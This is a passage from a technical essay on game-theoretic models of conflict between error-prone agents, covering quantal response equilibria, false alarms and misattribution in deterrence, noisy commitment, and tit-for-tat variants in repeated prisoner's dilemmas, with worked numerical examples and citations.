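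The change is abrupt because the peaceful equilibrium and the tipping point merge and vanish as λ falls to 9.45. Mathematicians call this a *fold*. Harris, McCallum and Harré proved in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* that the sudden changes in logit equilibria of two-player, two-action games are all folds or a related type called cusps. A fold also makes the collapse hard to reverse. If two agents become less precise for a while, perhaps because they meet situations unlike any they were trained on, they may start a war that continues after their precision recovers, since mutual striking is still an equilibrium.

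Very accurate agents are far from this danger. An agent that mistakenly strikes a peaceful rival once in a million decisions has a λ of about 27.6, and at that precision the feedback adds almost nothing.

### What happens when the stakes rise

The logit formula depends only on the product of λ and the payoffs, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ and makes agents err less often. Two agents with λ = 9 cannot sustain peace in the original game, but they can when all payoffs are doubled, and each then strikes 0.012% of the time.

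Making war worse for the victim, by contrast, makes peace harder to sustain. At λ = 10 there is a peaceful equilibrium when the victim gets −4, but none when it gets −6. An agent that strikes a peaceful rival by mistake still loses only 0.5, so it is no more careful than before, but its rival now loses more if it waits and is struck. The first-strike advantage *g* matters even more, because it determines how much an agent loses by striking a peaceful rival.

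| First-strike advantage *g* | Second-strike disadvantage *l* | Break-even error rate | Minimum λ for peace | Strike rate at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20% | 3.9 | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 11.1% | 9.45 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.5% | 16.9 | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 2.4% | 66 | 0.37% |

Raising *l* from 4 to 99.5 less than doubles the precision needed for peace, while raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by seven, because a player who strikes a peaceful rival then loses only 0.1. Reducing the gain from striking first, for example by protecting retaliatory forces, would therefore do more to prevent errors of judgement than making war more terrible.

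Unlike errors of judgement, some malfunctions occur at a rate that does not depend on the stakes. If a software fault makes an agent strike once in a thousand decisions, doubling the payoffs changes neither the fault rate nor the break-even rate. But such faults make errors of judgement more common. If both agents have λ = 10 and each also malfunctions and strikes with a fixed probability, whatever it decided, a malfunction rate above about 0.49% eliminates the peaceful equilibrium. At λ = 20 the limit is about 5.1%. The limit of 11.1% applies only to agents that otherwise choose perfectly.

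Real players may not become more careful in the way the logit formula predicts. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) found little support for this prediction in experiments with people. Under an alternative, the Luce rule, choices depend on the ratios of payoffs, so doubling every payoff has no effect. This rule fits some experiments better, but it requires positive payoffs, which the standoff game does not have.

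### From random play to equilibrium

When several equilibria exist, which one agents reach may depend on how they started. McKelvey and Palfrey suggested following the QRE from λ = 0, where every action is equally likely, as λ gradually rises. In almost every game this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium. The path can serve as a simple model of learning, in which players start knowing nothing and estimate payoffs more accurately with experience.

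In the standoff game, the equilibrium path that starts at λ = 0 leads to war. At λ = 0 both sides strike half the time. Against a rival that does this, holding earns −1.5 on average and striking earns 0.25, so both sides strike more often once they begin to respond to payoffs. The strike rate rises to about 84% at λ = 0.5 and 98% at λ = 1. A peaceful equilibrium appears only when λ passes 9.45, and by then both sides on this path strike almost every time.

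The *risk-dominant* choice here is to strike. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best response to a rival that chooses each action half the time. Mutual restraint would be risk-dominant only if *l* were less than 1 − *g*, which is 0.5 when *g* = 0.5. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, shows that the path always reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric games of this kind.

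Theodore Turocy claimed in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* that this also holds without symmetry. Zhang found that it does not, and published the correction with Hofbauer in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (2016). If one side has much larger payoffs, for instance, it responds to them sooner, and the other side may simply adapt to what the first side does.

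The path can depend on an action that nobody should ever take. Zhang starts with a game in which each player gets 5 if both choose the first action and 4 if both choose the second, and the path leads to the first. Adding a third action that is always worse than the second makes the path lead to the second instead, because at low precision players often choose the third action by mistake, and the second does well against it. If agents that learn from random exploration follow a similar path, they might settle on peace or war because of options they later abandon. Agents that start out holding, and expect their rivals to hold, can avoid the problem if their precision is high enough.

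### Threats that depend on a later choice

*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extended QRE to games in which players take turns. The method works backwards from the last decision, applying the logit formula to each decision and accounting for the error rates in later ones. Every action has some chance of occurring, so every threat has some chance of being tested.

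In the sequential game of the previous section, a defender that suffers an attack gets −2 by accepting and −10 by retaliating, so it retaliates with probability 1/(1 + e^(8λ)). The attacker is more likely to refrain than to attack only if this probability exceeds 1/11, which requires λ below about 0.29. An attacker as imprecise as that defender responds only weakly to the danger of retaliation. If the two share the same λ, the attacker attacks at least 44% of the time, whatever the value of λ. Error-prone retaliation can deter reliably only if the attacker is much more precise than the defender.

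The milder response, which left the attacker at −3 and the defender at −1.5, deters attacks far better. At λ = 3, the defender retaliates against 82% of attacks, and the attacker attacks in only 0.11% of cases, compared with 95% under the harsher response. As both sides become more precise, a credible threat deters more attacks, while a threat the defender would regret carrying out deters fewer.

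### Statistical models of crises

Political scientists have used QRE to analyse real conflicts. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) cites Curtis Signorino's 1999 work as an early application. Signorino argued that a state deciding whether to escalate has to anticipate its opponent's reply, which an ordinary regression of war on the states' characteristics leaves out.

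In a model of this kind, each side's payoffs are a weighted sum of measurable factors, such as military strength and alliances. The sequential version of QRE then gives the probability of each outcome, from the status quo to war, and the researcher chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes most likely. The fitted model can show, for example, whether a stronger defender faces fewer attacks because it is more likely to resist or because its resistance hurts the attacker more.

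These models cannot estimate precision, λ, separately from the payoffs, because the two enter only as a product. Careless states with a lot at stake therefore produce the same data as careful states with little at stake. So an estimate from past crises cannot show how error-prone the governments were, let alone how error-prone an automated agent would be in their place.

Political scientists use both Nash equilibrium and QRE to estimate payoffs from people's choices (Holt and Palfrey 2022, *Bilateral Conflict*). In a laboratory game with known payoffs, Holt and Palfrey found that a logit QRE model recovered those payoffs but a Nash model did not. This supports estimation with QRE when the experimenter controls the game, but historians of a crisis do not know for certain which game the governments were playing.

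### Can QRE be wrong?

Researchers usually choose λ after seeing the data, so a good fit may be weak evidence for the model. In the standoff game, every common strike rate below 11.1% or above 50% has a positive λ that fits it. Haile and colleagues report that most studies also estimate a new λ for each version of an experiment.

They proved a stronger result about the errors. If we can choose any error distribution with mean zero, QRE can match any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. This remains true if we require the errors for different actions to be independent or to have the same distribution, as long as we don't require both.

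Suppose both sides strike 30% of the time. Holding then earns −0.5 and striking earns 0.35, so the agents choose the better action, striking, less than half the time. The logit formula cannot produce this at any λ, but other errors in judging payoffs can. Suppose each agent judges the payoff from striking correctly, but overestimates the payoff from holding by 1 with probability 70% and underestimates it by 7/3 with probability 30%. These errors average zero, and they make each agent hold 70% of the time.

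Goeree and colleagues replied in 2005 with *regular* QRE, which restricts behaviour directly. Every action must have some chance of occurring, and the probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. Raising the payoff of one action alone must make it more likely, and better actions must be more likely than worse ones. In the standoff game, the last condition rules out any common strike rate between 11.1% and 50%, because striking is the better action at those rates and so must occur more than half the time.

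Some QRE predictions hold for every precision and a wide range of error distributions. Holt and Palfrey describe an attacker choosing between two targets and a defender choosing which to protect. If an attack on the first target becomes equally more effective against both defences, Nash equilibrium predicts that the attacker will choose it no more often, because the defender will protect it more. QRE predicts that the attacker will choose it more often, as people did in their experiment. In the price example, the predicted average of 128 used a λ estimated from an earlier experiment and was close to the average price people chose, 121.

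The two camps disagree less than they may seem to. Haile and colleagues say their theorem criticizes only treating a good fit as evidence for QRE, not QRE itself. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, agree that QRE without restrictions is "completely vacuous", but they consider the logit formula somewhat arbitrary and the predictions of regular QRE often weak. They propose a version between the two, in which all players err in the same way, only differences in payoffs matter, and the names of the actions make no difference. A language model trained to avoid anything called an "attack" would violate the last condition.

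The collapse of restraint does not depend on the exact logit formula. With normally distributed errors, the peaceful equilibrium of the standoff game also disappears, but at a strike rate of about 1.8% rather than 2.4%. To predict whether a particular pair of agents is close to that point, one would have to estimate their precision in one game and check that the estimate also predicts their behaviour in another.

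## Theory: false alarms, missed attacks and misattribution

In the games so far, players made mistakes but never misread what a rival had done. Real defenders have to infer a rival's actions from radar tracks, network logs and intelligence reports, any of which may mislead them. Doubtful evidence also gives an attacker less reason to hold back, since it may be blamed anyway.

### Why most alarms are false

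Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real. Suppose an attack occurs in some period with probability *a*, a sensor detects it with probability *d*, and the sensor gives a false alarm in a peaceful period with probability *f*. The chance is then

*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

A sensor might detect 99% of attacks and give a false alarm in one of every thousand peaceful periods. How much an agent should trust it depends on how common attacks are.

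| Probability of attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

If only one period in a million contains an attack, detecting every attack instead of 99% of them would leave the chance that an alarm is real at 0.1%, because almost all alarms come from peaceful periods. Making false alarms ten times rarer would raise that chance to about 1%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that looks for intruders in computer networks. In an earlier version, Axelsson (1999) put the rate such software needs at around one in 100,000 and doubted that anyone could achieve it.

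*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were successful attacks. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched a detection rule but had an innocent business explanation. A better sensor would not remove that last group, because the software had detected the activity accurately and the only doubt was whether it was malicious.

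People often neglect base rates when they judge such evidence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. An officer who hears that a sensor is "99% accurate" and treats its alarm as 99% certain makes the same mistake.

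A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If the probability of an attack is one in a million, an alarm from one sensor has a 0.1% chance of being real, and a simultaneous alarm from two such sensors has a 49.5% chance. But if a tenth of one sensor's false alarms also affect the other, the chance that a two-sensor alarm is real falls to about 1%.

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a strike. In the standoff game, a side should strike once it thinks the chance that its rival is striking exceeds 11.1%. If that chance is one in a thousand before any alarm, an alarm from the single sensor raises it well above the threshold, even though the alarm is slightly more likely to be false than real.

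### A deterrence game with false alarms

The frequency of attack is a fixed input to Bayes' rule, but attackers decide whether to attack partly by guessing how the defender will respond to alarms. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse this with a game in which the attacker moves first and the defender then sees either an alarm or nothing. Each cell of the payoff table gives the attacker's payoff, then the defender's.

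| | Defender holds | Defender retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker refrains** | 1, 1 | −*z*, *g* |
| **Attacker attacks** | *x*, −*l* | 0, 0 |

Here *x* is the reward for an attack that goes unpunished, and *z* is the harm to an attacker that suffers retaliation without having attacked. Let *x* = 2 and *z* = 4, with *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 4 as in the standoff game. The attacker would gain by attacking if the defender's response were fixed, so only the prospect of retaliation deters it. Retaliation is credible because a defender that knows it is under attack gets 0 by retaliating and −4 by holding.

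An attack always sets off the alarm. If the attacker refrains, the alarm still goes off with probability π. When π is zero, the attacker gets 1 by refraining and 0 by attacking, so it refrains and deterrence is complete.

With a small positive π, neither side can follow a predictable rule. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would know that every alarm was false and ignore it, so the attacker could attack without risk. If the attacker always attacked, the defender would retaliate after every alarm, and the attacker would do better to refrain. The only equilibrium is therefore *mixed*. The attacker attacks with probability *p*\*, and the defender retaliates after an alarm with probability *r*\*. Without an alarm, the defender always holds.

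Each probability has to leave the other side indifferent. An attacker that refrains gets 1, minus a loss of 1 + *z* whenever a false alarm leads to retaliation, so its average payoff is 1 − π*r*(1 + *z*). Attacking earns (1 − *r*)*x*. The two are equal when

*r*\* = (*x* − 1) / (*x* − π(1 + *z*)).

For the defender, retaliating and holding are equally good when the chance that an alarm is real is 11.1%, as in the standoff game. By Bayes' rule, this happens when

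*p*\* / (1 − *p*\*) = π(1 − *g*) / *l*.

| False-alarm rate π | Attack probability *p*\* | Retaliation after an alarm *r*\* | Retaliation per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.62% | 57% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% | 7.4% |
| 15% | 1.8% | 80% | 13.2% |

Deliberate attacks become rarer as false alarms do, so a very good sensor deters almost all attacks. Raising π from 1% to 10% makes retaliation almost thirteen times as common, because false alarms and real attacks both increase and the defender responds to a larger share of alarms. At every rate in the table, eight out of nine retaliations hit a party that did nothing, because the defender is willing to retaliate when it believes there is an 11.1% chance that the party attacked.

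How often each side attacks or retaliates depends only on the other side's payoffs. If attacking becomes more tempting, the defender retaliates more often, but the attack rate stays the same. The political scientist George Tsebelis used this logic in 1989 to argue that higher fines make the police work less and leave crime unchanged. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider that result extreme, because it requires the police to respond without limit to the slightest change in crime. With a more gradual response, higher fines reduce both crime and policing.

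Once π reaches 1/(1 + *z*), which is 20% here, an attacker does no better by refraining than by attacking, even if retaliation is certain after every alarm. If *z* were 99, the limit would be 1%. Making retaliation harsher on the innocent therefore lowers the limit on false alarms, as long as the guilty fare no worse than before. If retaliation hurt guilty and innocent alike by a further 10, the limit would rise from 20% to 73%. The limit depends on how much worse off an attacker expects to be if it attacks than if it refrains.

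Missed attacks do less damage than false alarms in this game. If π is 1% and the defender detects only 80% of attacks, the retaliation probability rises from 51% to about 65%, and the attack probability from 0.12% to 0.16%. Deterrence fails completely only if the defender misses more than 47.5% of attacks. Beyond that point, too few attacks are met with retaliation to deter the attacker, even if the defender retaliates after every alarm.

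A potential attacker has a reason to prove that it is holding back, since false alarms hurt it too. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that states often prefer to conceal their weapons, partly because revealing them makes a state more vulnerable if war comes. A rival that inspects the weapons may also doubt that it has seen them all, so it can still misjudge the inspection.

A similar problem arises when an aggressor chooses how much to take. In a model by Wolitzky, a claimant seizes part of a prize, and the other side sees the size of the claim only roughly before deciding whether to fight. Both would prefer the claimant to take 99% and the other side to accept. But a claim of 99% looks almost the same as one of 100%, so claiming less barely reduces the risk of a fight. In every equilibrium where conflict isn't certain, the claimant demands everything and accepts some risk of a fight.

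### When several parties could be guilty

When there are several possible attackers, a defender can also blame the wrong one. In 1998, the US Department of Defense traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi and blamed Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models such cases.

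At most one of several attackers gets an opportunity to strike. It gains a private benefit from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender sees a signal, which may point to an attacker, and decides whom to punish. It gains from punishing the guilty but loses from punishing the innocent, so it retaliates only against a party it considers likely enough to be guilty. An attacker strikes if its benefit exceeds the *increase* in its chance of suffering retaliation, so a risk it would face even if it did nothing does not deter it.

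In this model, aggression by one party emboldens the others. Suppose two attackers are equally hard to tell apart and attack equally often, so the defender considers each 50% likely to be guilty. If one begins attacking three times as often, suspicion of the other falls to 25%. A defender that requires 40% confidence then stops retaliating against the quieter attacker, which becomes freer to attack. An agent that often malfunctions can likewise weaken deterrence of parties that have no connection with it, because the defender's suspicion depends on how often a party attacks and not on whether it meant to.

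Baliga and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one equilibrium despite this feedback, whereas the feedback in the standoff game produces two. If every attacker doubled its attack rate, each would remain at least as suspect as before and would face just as much retaliation.

An attacker can also try to direct suspicion elsewhere. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. The model predicts that attackers will imitate parties that are already aggressive or whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against them is more convincing. Someone who wanted a war between America and China could also stage an attack that looked Chinese, as Baliga pointed out in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018).

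### Better detection can weaken deterrence

Whether better information deters attackers depends on which errors it removes.

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never increases them |
| More attacks detected, all correctly attributed | Never increases them |
| More attacks detected, with attribution just as accurate | Never increases them |
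| More attacks detected, but hard to attribute | Can increase them |
| Finer distinctions among alarms that already bring retaliation | Can increase them |

The last result holds even with one attacker. Baliga and colleagues imagine that the United States sees suspicious traffic from North Korean servers after 75% of North Korean attacks, and 25% of the time when there is no attack. With the payoffs in their example, North Korea attacks 25% of the time, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of alarms. Analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and can find it in a quarter of attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find it. An alarm without the code is now weaker evidence of an attack, because some real attacks would have revealed the code. The United States retaliates after only a third of these weaker alarms, and North Korea attacks 33%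 of the time. Treating both kinds of alarm alike would deter more attacks, but once an alarm arrives, a defender that can tell them apart has no reason to treat them alike.

In another example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who is guilty. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks and attributes the rest correctly. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, attributes a third correctly and blames Israel for the other third. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. When Iran sees signs of an Israeli attack, it is 76% sure that Israel is responsible, which is just enough for it to retaliate.

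Suppose Iran now detects the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. Evidence against Saudi Arabia becomes too weak to act on, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look like Israeli ones, which makes Iran less sure of Israel's guilt too. Iran stops retaliating, and both Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

Iran would be better off going back to missing those Israeli attacks than blaming them on someone else. Both errors let the guilty party escape retaliation, but misattribution also makes the evidence against another party less reliable. Baliga and colleagues prove that turning such misattributions into missed attacks never increases the attack rate, provided the misattributed signal was not already leading the defender to retaliate against the guilty party. They assume, however, that an attack does the same damage whether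 or not the defender notices it. A defender that could limit the damage by repairing its systems would have another reason to want to know about an attack.

### Retaliation as a classifier

An alliance, or a set of automated systems, needs a rule for combining several assessments of whether an attack has happened. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) treats this rule as a classifier, a procedure that sorts cases into attacks and non-attacks. Its *true-positive rate* is the chance of retaliation after a real attack. Its *false-positive rate* is the chance of retaliation against a party that did not attack.

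Four allies vote on whether to retaliate, and the alliance retaliates if the votes in favour reach a threshold. An attacker that gains *B* from an unpunished attack and loses *C* from a punished one will attack if the alliance's true-positive rate is below *B*/(*B* + *C*). In Aambø's most favourable case, each ally has an 85% chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 5% chance otherwise. The binomial formula gives the following rates for the alliance.

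| Votes needed | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Deters attackers with *B*/*C* up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 18.5% | 1,974 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 82 |
| 3 | 89.0% | 0.05% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% | 1.1 |

Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes in 14 scenarios, some with much less reliable allies. Equal weights did best overall, and giving one ally the whole decision did worst. Aambø compared voting thresholds using Youden's *J*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A threshold of two votes out of four usually scored highest. Aambø calls this majority rule, although a strict majority of four would be three. Excluding one scenario in which the allies were almost guessing, the two-vote threshold had an average true-positive rate of 92% and an average false-positive rate of 12%.

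Aambø does not make one good argument for Youden's *J*. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, an attacker compares the benefit of attacking with how much attacking increases its risk of retaliation. For a single attacker this increase is exactly *J*, so the highest *J* deters the most attackers.

But *J* does not account for how rarely attacks occur, so it is a poor measure of how many accidents to expect. With a false-positive rate of 12%, an alliance that faced six separate peaceful crises would have a 54% chance of retaliating wrongly at least once. In the favourable case above, requiring three votes instead of two would make wrongful retaliation 29 times rarer and still deter any attacker whose gain was less than eight times its possible loss. An alliance that faces only such attackers should prefer three votes, even though *J* is lower.

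These rates assume that the allies err independently, which Aambø admits is "highly unlikely in a real scenario" because allies share intelligence and influence one another. The assumption matters most for strict thresholds. When three votes are needed, independent allies retaliate wrongly 0.05% of the time. If they all relied on the same report, the rate would be 5%, and requiring all four votes would not reduce it. If they relied on a single report one time in ten and judged independently otherwise, the rate would still be about 0.5%.

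### Threats that the attacker cannot see clearly

A defender can often do better by fixing its response in advance than by deciding after each alarm. In the deterrence game with 1% false alarms, if the defender sets an agent to retaliate after 52% of alarms, the attacker always does better to refrain. Every alarm is then false, so a defender that could still decide would call off the retaliation, and the threat would fail.

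Baliga and colleagues prove that the defender's best commitment makes no attacker more likely to attack. It does not call for more retaliation after every signal, because some ambiguous signals become more likely to be false alarms once attacks are rarer. They also find that adding a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, since a defender unsure who is guilty may use it in place of a harsher one. Zagare's case for milder threats, which seems to conflict with this finding, concerns defenders who might not retaliate at all. Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender wants to retaliate once it is sure enough who attacked.

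Commitment can influence only an attacker that knows about it. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in observing the commitment destroys its value. The sequential threat game from earlier illustrates the argument. Suppose the defender decides beforehand whether to automate retaliation. Automating lowers its payoff by 0.1, and without automation it will accept the loss from an attack. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

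| | Attacker refrains | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender automates** | −0.1, 0 | −10.1, −10 |
| **Defender does not automate** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If the attacker sees the defender's choice perfectly, the defender automates, the attacker refrains, and the defender loses only 0.1. Now suppose the attacker's intelligence is wrong 1% of the time. An attacker that was certain the defender had automated would dismiss any contrary report as an error and refrain anyway. The defender could then avoid the 0.1 loss by not automating, without being attacked, so always automating cannot be part of an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is for the defender not to automate and for the attacker to attack. This remains true even if the error rate is one in a million.

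van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies. If the defender automates 91% of the time, the attacker has reason to take a contrary report seriously. There is an equilibrium in which it then attacks after 5.3% of reports that the defender has not automated, and refrains after every report that it has. This is just enough to make automation worth its cost. The defender loses 0.105 on average, almost the same as with perfect observation and far less than the 2 it loses in Bagwell's equilibrium. As the noise shrinks to zero, the probability of automation approaches 100%.

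In a third equilibrium, the defender automates only 0.1% of the time. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, found the same pattern in Bagwell's example, with one equilibrium without commitment, one with little and one with a lot. The high-commitment equilibrium survives in Bagwell's example as long as the observation is at least 75% accurate, compared with about 84% in the automation game.

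Van Damme and Hurkens give theoretical reasons to expect high commitment, and early evidence supports them. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested a similar game with students. With 1% noise, 19 of the 20 first movers chose the committed action by the fifth round. With 10% noise, 9 of 11 did so in each of the last three rounds of a longer session. The second movers mostly believed the signal they received, which is enough for commitment to work.

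Malfunctions can make commitment effective even without mixed strategies. If the defender always intends to automate but the system sometimes fails to switch on, a report that it is off may be true, so the attacker cannot simply dismiss it. When such failures are roughly ten times as common as errors in the attacker's intelligence, the attacker should act on every report, and the defender should always try to automate. If the system never failed, the defender would find it harder to convince an attacker that trusted the defender's reputation more than its own intelligence.

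Bagwell's result also requires every possible report to have some chance of occurring whatever the first mover does. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) finds that when two firms choose how much to produce, the first keeps its advantage if the noise is confined to a narrow enough range. Bagwell's argument would also not apply to evidence that could not exist without the commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, for games with any number of players, small noise always leaves at least one of the perfect-observation outcomes approximately intact, except in special cases such as exact ties in payoffs.

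An attacker may also have to spend resources to find out what the defender has done. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even when looking takes few resources, commitment can lose its value in many standard games. An attacker that is sure what it will find has no reason to look, so the defender has no reason to commit. If the defender sometimes errs, as in quantal response equilibrium, checking is worthwhile and commitment regains its value. Letting attackers inspect the commitment without spending resources would remove the problem, though it might also show them how to disable the system.

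## Theory: how one error spreads in repeated dealings

Rivals usually meet more than once, and each bases its next move on what it thinks the other did last time. The prospect of future meetings can make restraint worthwhile when it would not be in a single encounter. Repeated meetings also let one error have lasting effects, because the victim may retaliate and the other side may then retaliate in turn.

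### Tit for tat with errors

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to hold or strike (called "cooperate" and "defect" in the literature).

| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A strikes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Striking earns more whatever the other side does, so in a single round both players strike and get 1 instead of 3. If they expect to keep meeting, the threat of later retaliation can make holding worthwhile. The best-known retaliatory rule is *tit for tat*, which holds in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous after doing very well in computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

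Two agents that play tit for tat without errors both hold forever. If A strikes once by mistake, B copies the strike in the next round, while A copies B's restraint and holds. In the round after that, A copies B's strike and B copies A's restraint. They keep taking turns striking until another error occurs.

Suppose each agent has a small probability ε of doing the opposite of what tit for tat prescribes, independently in every round. A's first move starts a chain: B copies it in round two, A copies it back in round three, and so on. B's first move starts a second chain. An error switches a chain from "hold" to "strike" or from "strike" to "hold". Both switches are equally likely, so in the long run each chain spends half its time on "hold". The chains are independent, so both agents hold in a quarter of rounds, both strike in another quarter, and only one strikes in the remaining half.

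Each agent averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 instead of 3, whether errors occur once in a hundred rounds or once in a million. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same average. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) had already shown that tit for tat does drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

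Even this result depends on agents sometimes holding by mistake when they should have struck, because each such mistake ends one chain of retaliation. If these mistakes are a tenth as common as mistaken strikes, each chain is on "hold" only one eleventh of the time, so both agents hold in 0.8% of rounds and both strike in 83%. If the only errors are mistaken strikes, the agents end up striking each other forever. False alarms have the same effect as mistaken strikes, because an agent that misreads restraint as a strike will strike in the next round.

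### Ways to stop the retaliation

*Generous tit for tat* always holds after the other agent holds, and also holds after some strikes, typically one in three. *Contrite tit for tat* keeps track of who is at fault. An agent that strikes without provocation loses its good standing and regains it by holding while the other agent retaliates once. *Win-stay, lose-shift*, also called Pavlov, repeats a move that earned 3 or 5 and changes a move that earned 0 or 1. It therefore holds whenever both agents made the same move in the last round.

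The table shows how long one error disturbs two agents that follow the same rule, and what happens when an agent following that rule meets a rival that always strikes.

| Rule | Rounds with a strike after one malfunction | Rounds with a strike after one false alarm | Average payoff of a rival that always strikes | Average payoff of the rule against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Until another error | Until another error | 1 | 1 |
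| Generous | 3 on average | 2 on average | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| Contrite | 2 | Until another error | 1 | 1 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

An agent can be generous without inviting exploitation, as Molander showed, but only up to a point. Suppose a rival strikes once and then goes back to holding. It gets 5 in the first round and, if the agent forgives with probability *q*, an average of 3*q* in the second. Holding in both rounds would have earned it 6, so striking pays if *q* exceeds one third. A theorem by Boerlijst and colleagues shows that if the agent forgives one strike in three after holding, and holds two times in three after both sides have struck, every rival averages 3 whatever it does. A rival could therefore always strike without lowering its average, while the agent's average would fall to 0.5.

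Contrition does not make an agent easier to exploit, but it works only if the agent at fault knows what it did. Suppose A holds back and B misreads this as an unprovoked strike. B strikes back and expects no further retaliation. A sees B's strike as unprovoked and retaliates, which B treats as a new offence. Each agent treats its own strikes as justified, and the two alternate strikes as they would under ordinary tit for tat. Contrition can therefore stop retaliation after a malfunction that the agent's owner can detect, but not after a false alarm.

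Pavlov recovers from both kinds of error, but it holds back every other round against a rival that always strikes. With the payoffs above, a rival that strikes a Pavlov player once gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of peace. If the dealings might end before the second round, striking has the higher expected payoff. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, found that Pavlov did unexpectedly well in simulations where successful strategies spread and new ones kept appearing, but Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, concluded that it was not robust. They found generosity highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and contrition more effective against players that had.

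The payoffs explain part of the disagreement. Boerlijst and colleagues ran simulations starting with agents that always strike, with one malfunction per thousand moves. When a lone striker got 3.5, contrite tit for tat or a close variant prevailed in 71 of 100 runs, and Pavlov or a close variant in 20. When a lone striker got 5.5, the contrite rules prevailed in 79 runs and Pavlov in none. These simulations contained no false alarms, which would have hurt the contrite rules most. Boerlijst and colleagues also propose Prudent Pavlov, a rule that recovers from both kinds of error and resists invasion by other strategies.

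Mistakes can also protect a strategy. If everyone plays tit for tat and nobody errs, an agent that always holds does just as well, because there is never a strike to retaliate against. Such agents can spread by chance until strikers can exploit them. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Robert Boyd showed that a constant risk of mistakes removes this weakness for any strategy that is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Ordinary tit for tat does not meet this condition, because a patient victim of an accidental strike would do better to hold, which restores a payoff of 3 per round, than to retaliate, which starts an alternation that averages 2.5. A modified tit for tat meets it, but so does always striking, so mistakes can make either peace or war more stable.

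### Punishment when everyone is innocent

When observation is noisy, an agent that punishes apparent cheating will sometimes punish others that did nothing wrong, but an agent that forgives too readily deters nobody. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel whose members agree to limit output and keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when someone cheats and when demand is weak. The firms can still keep the agreement by starting a price war of fixed length whenever the price drops below a set level.

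If the threat of a price war keeps every firm from cheating, then weak demand causes every price war, and every firm knows it. They have to fight anyway, because if they excused low prices, a firm could overproduce and blame weak demand.

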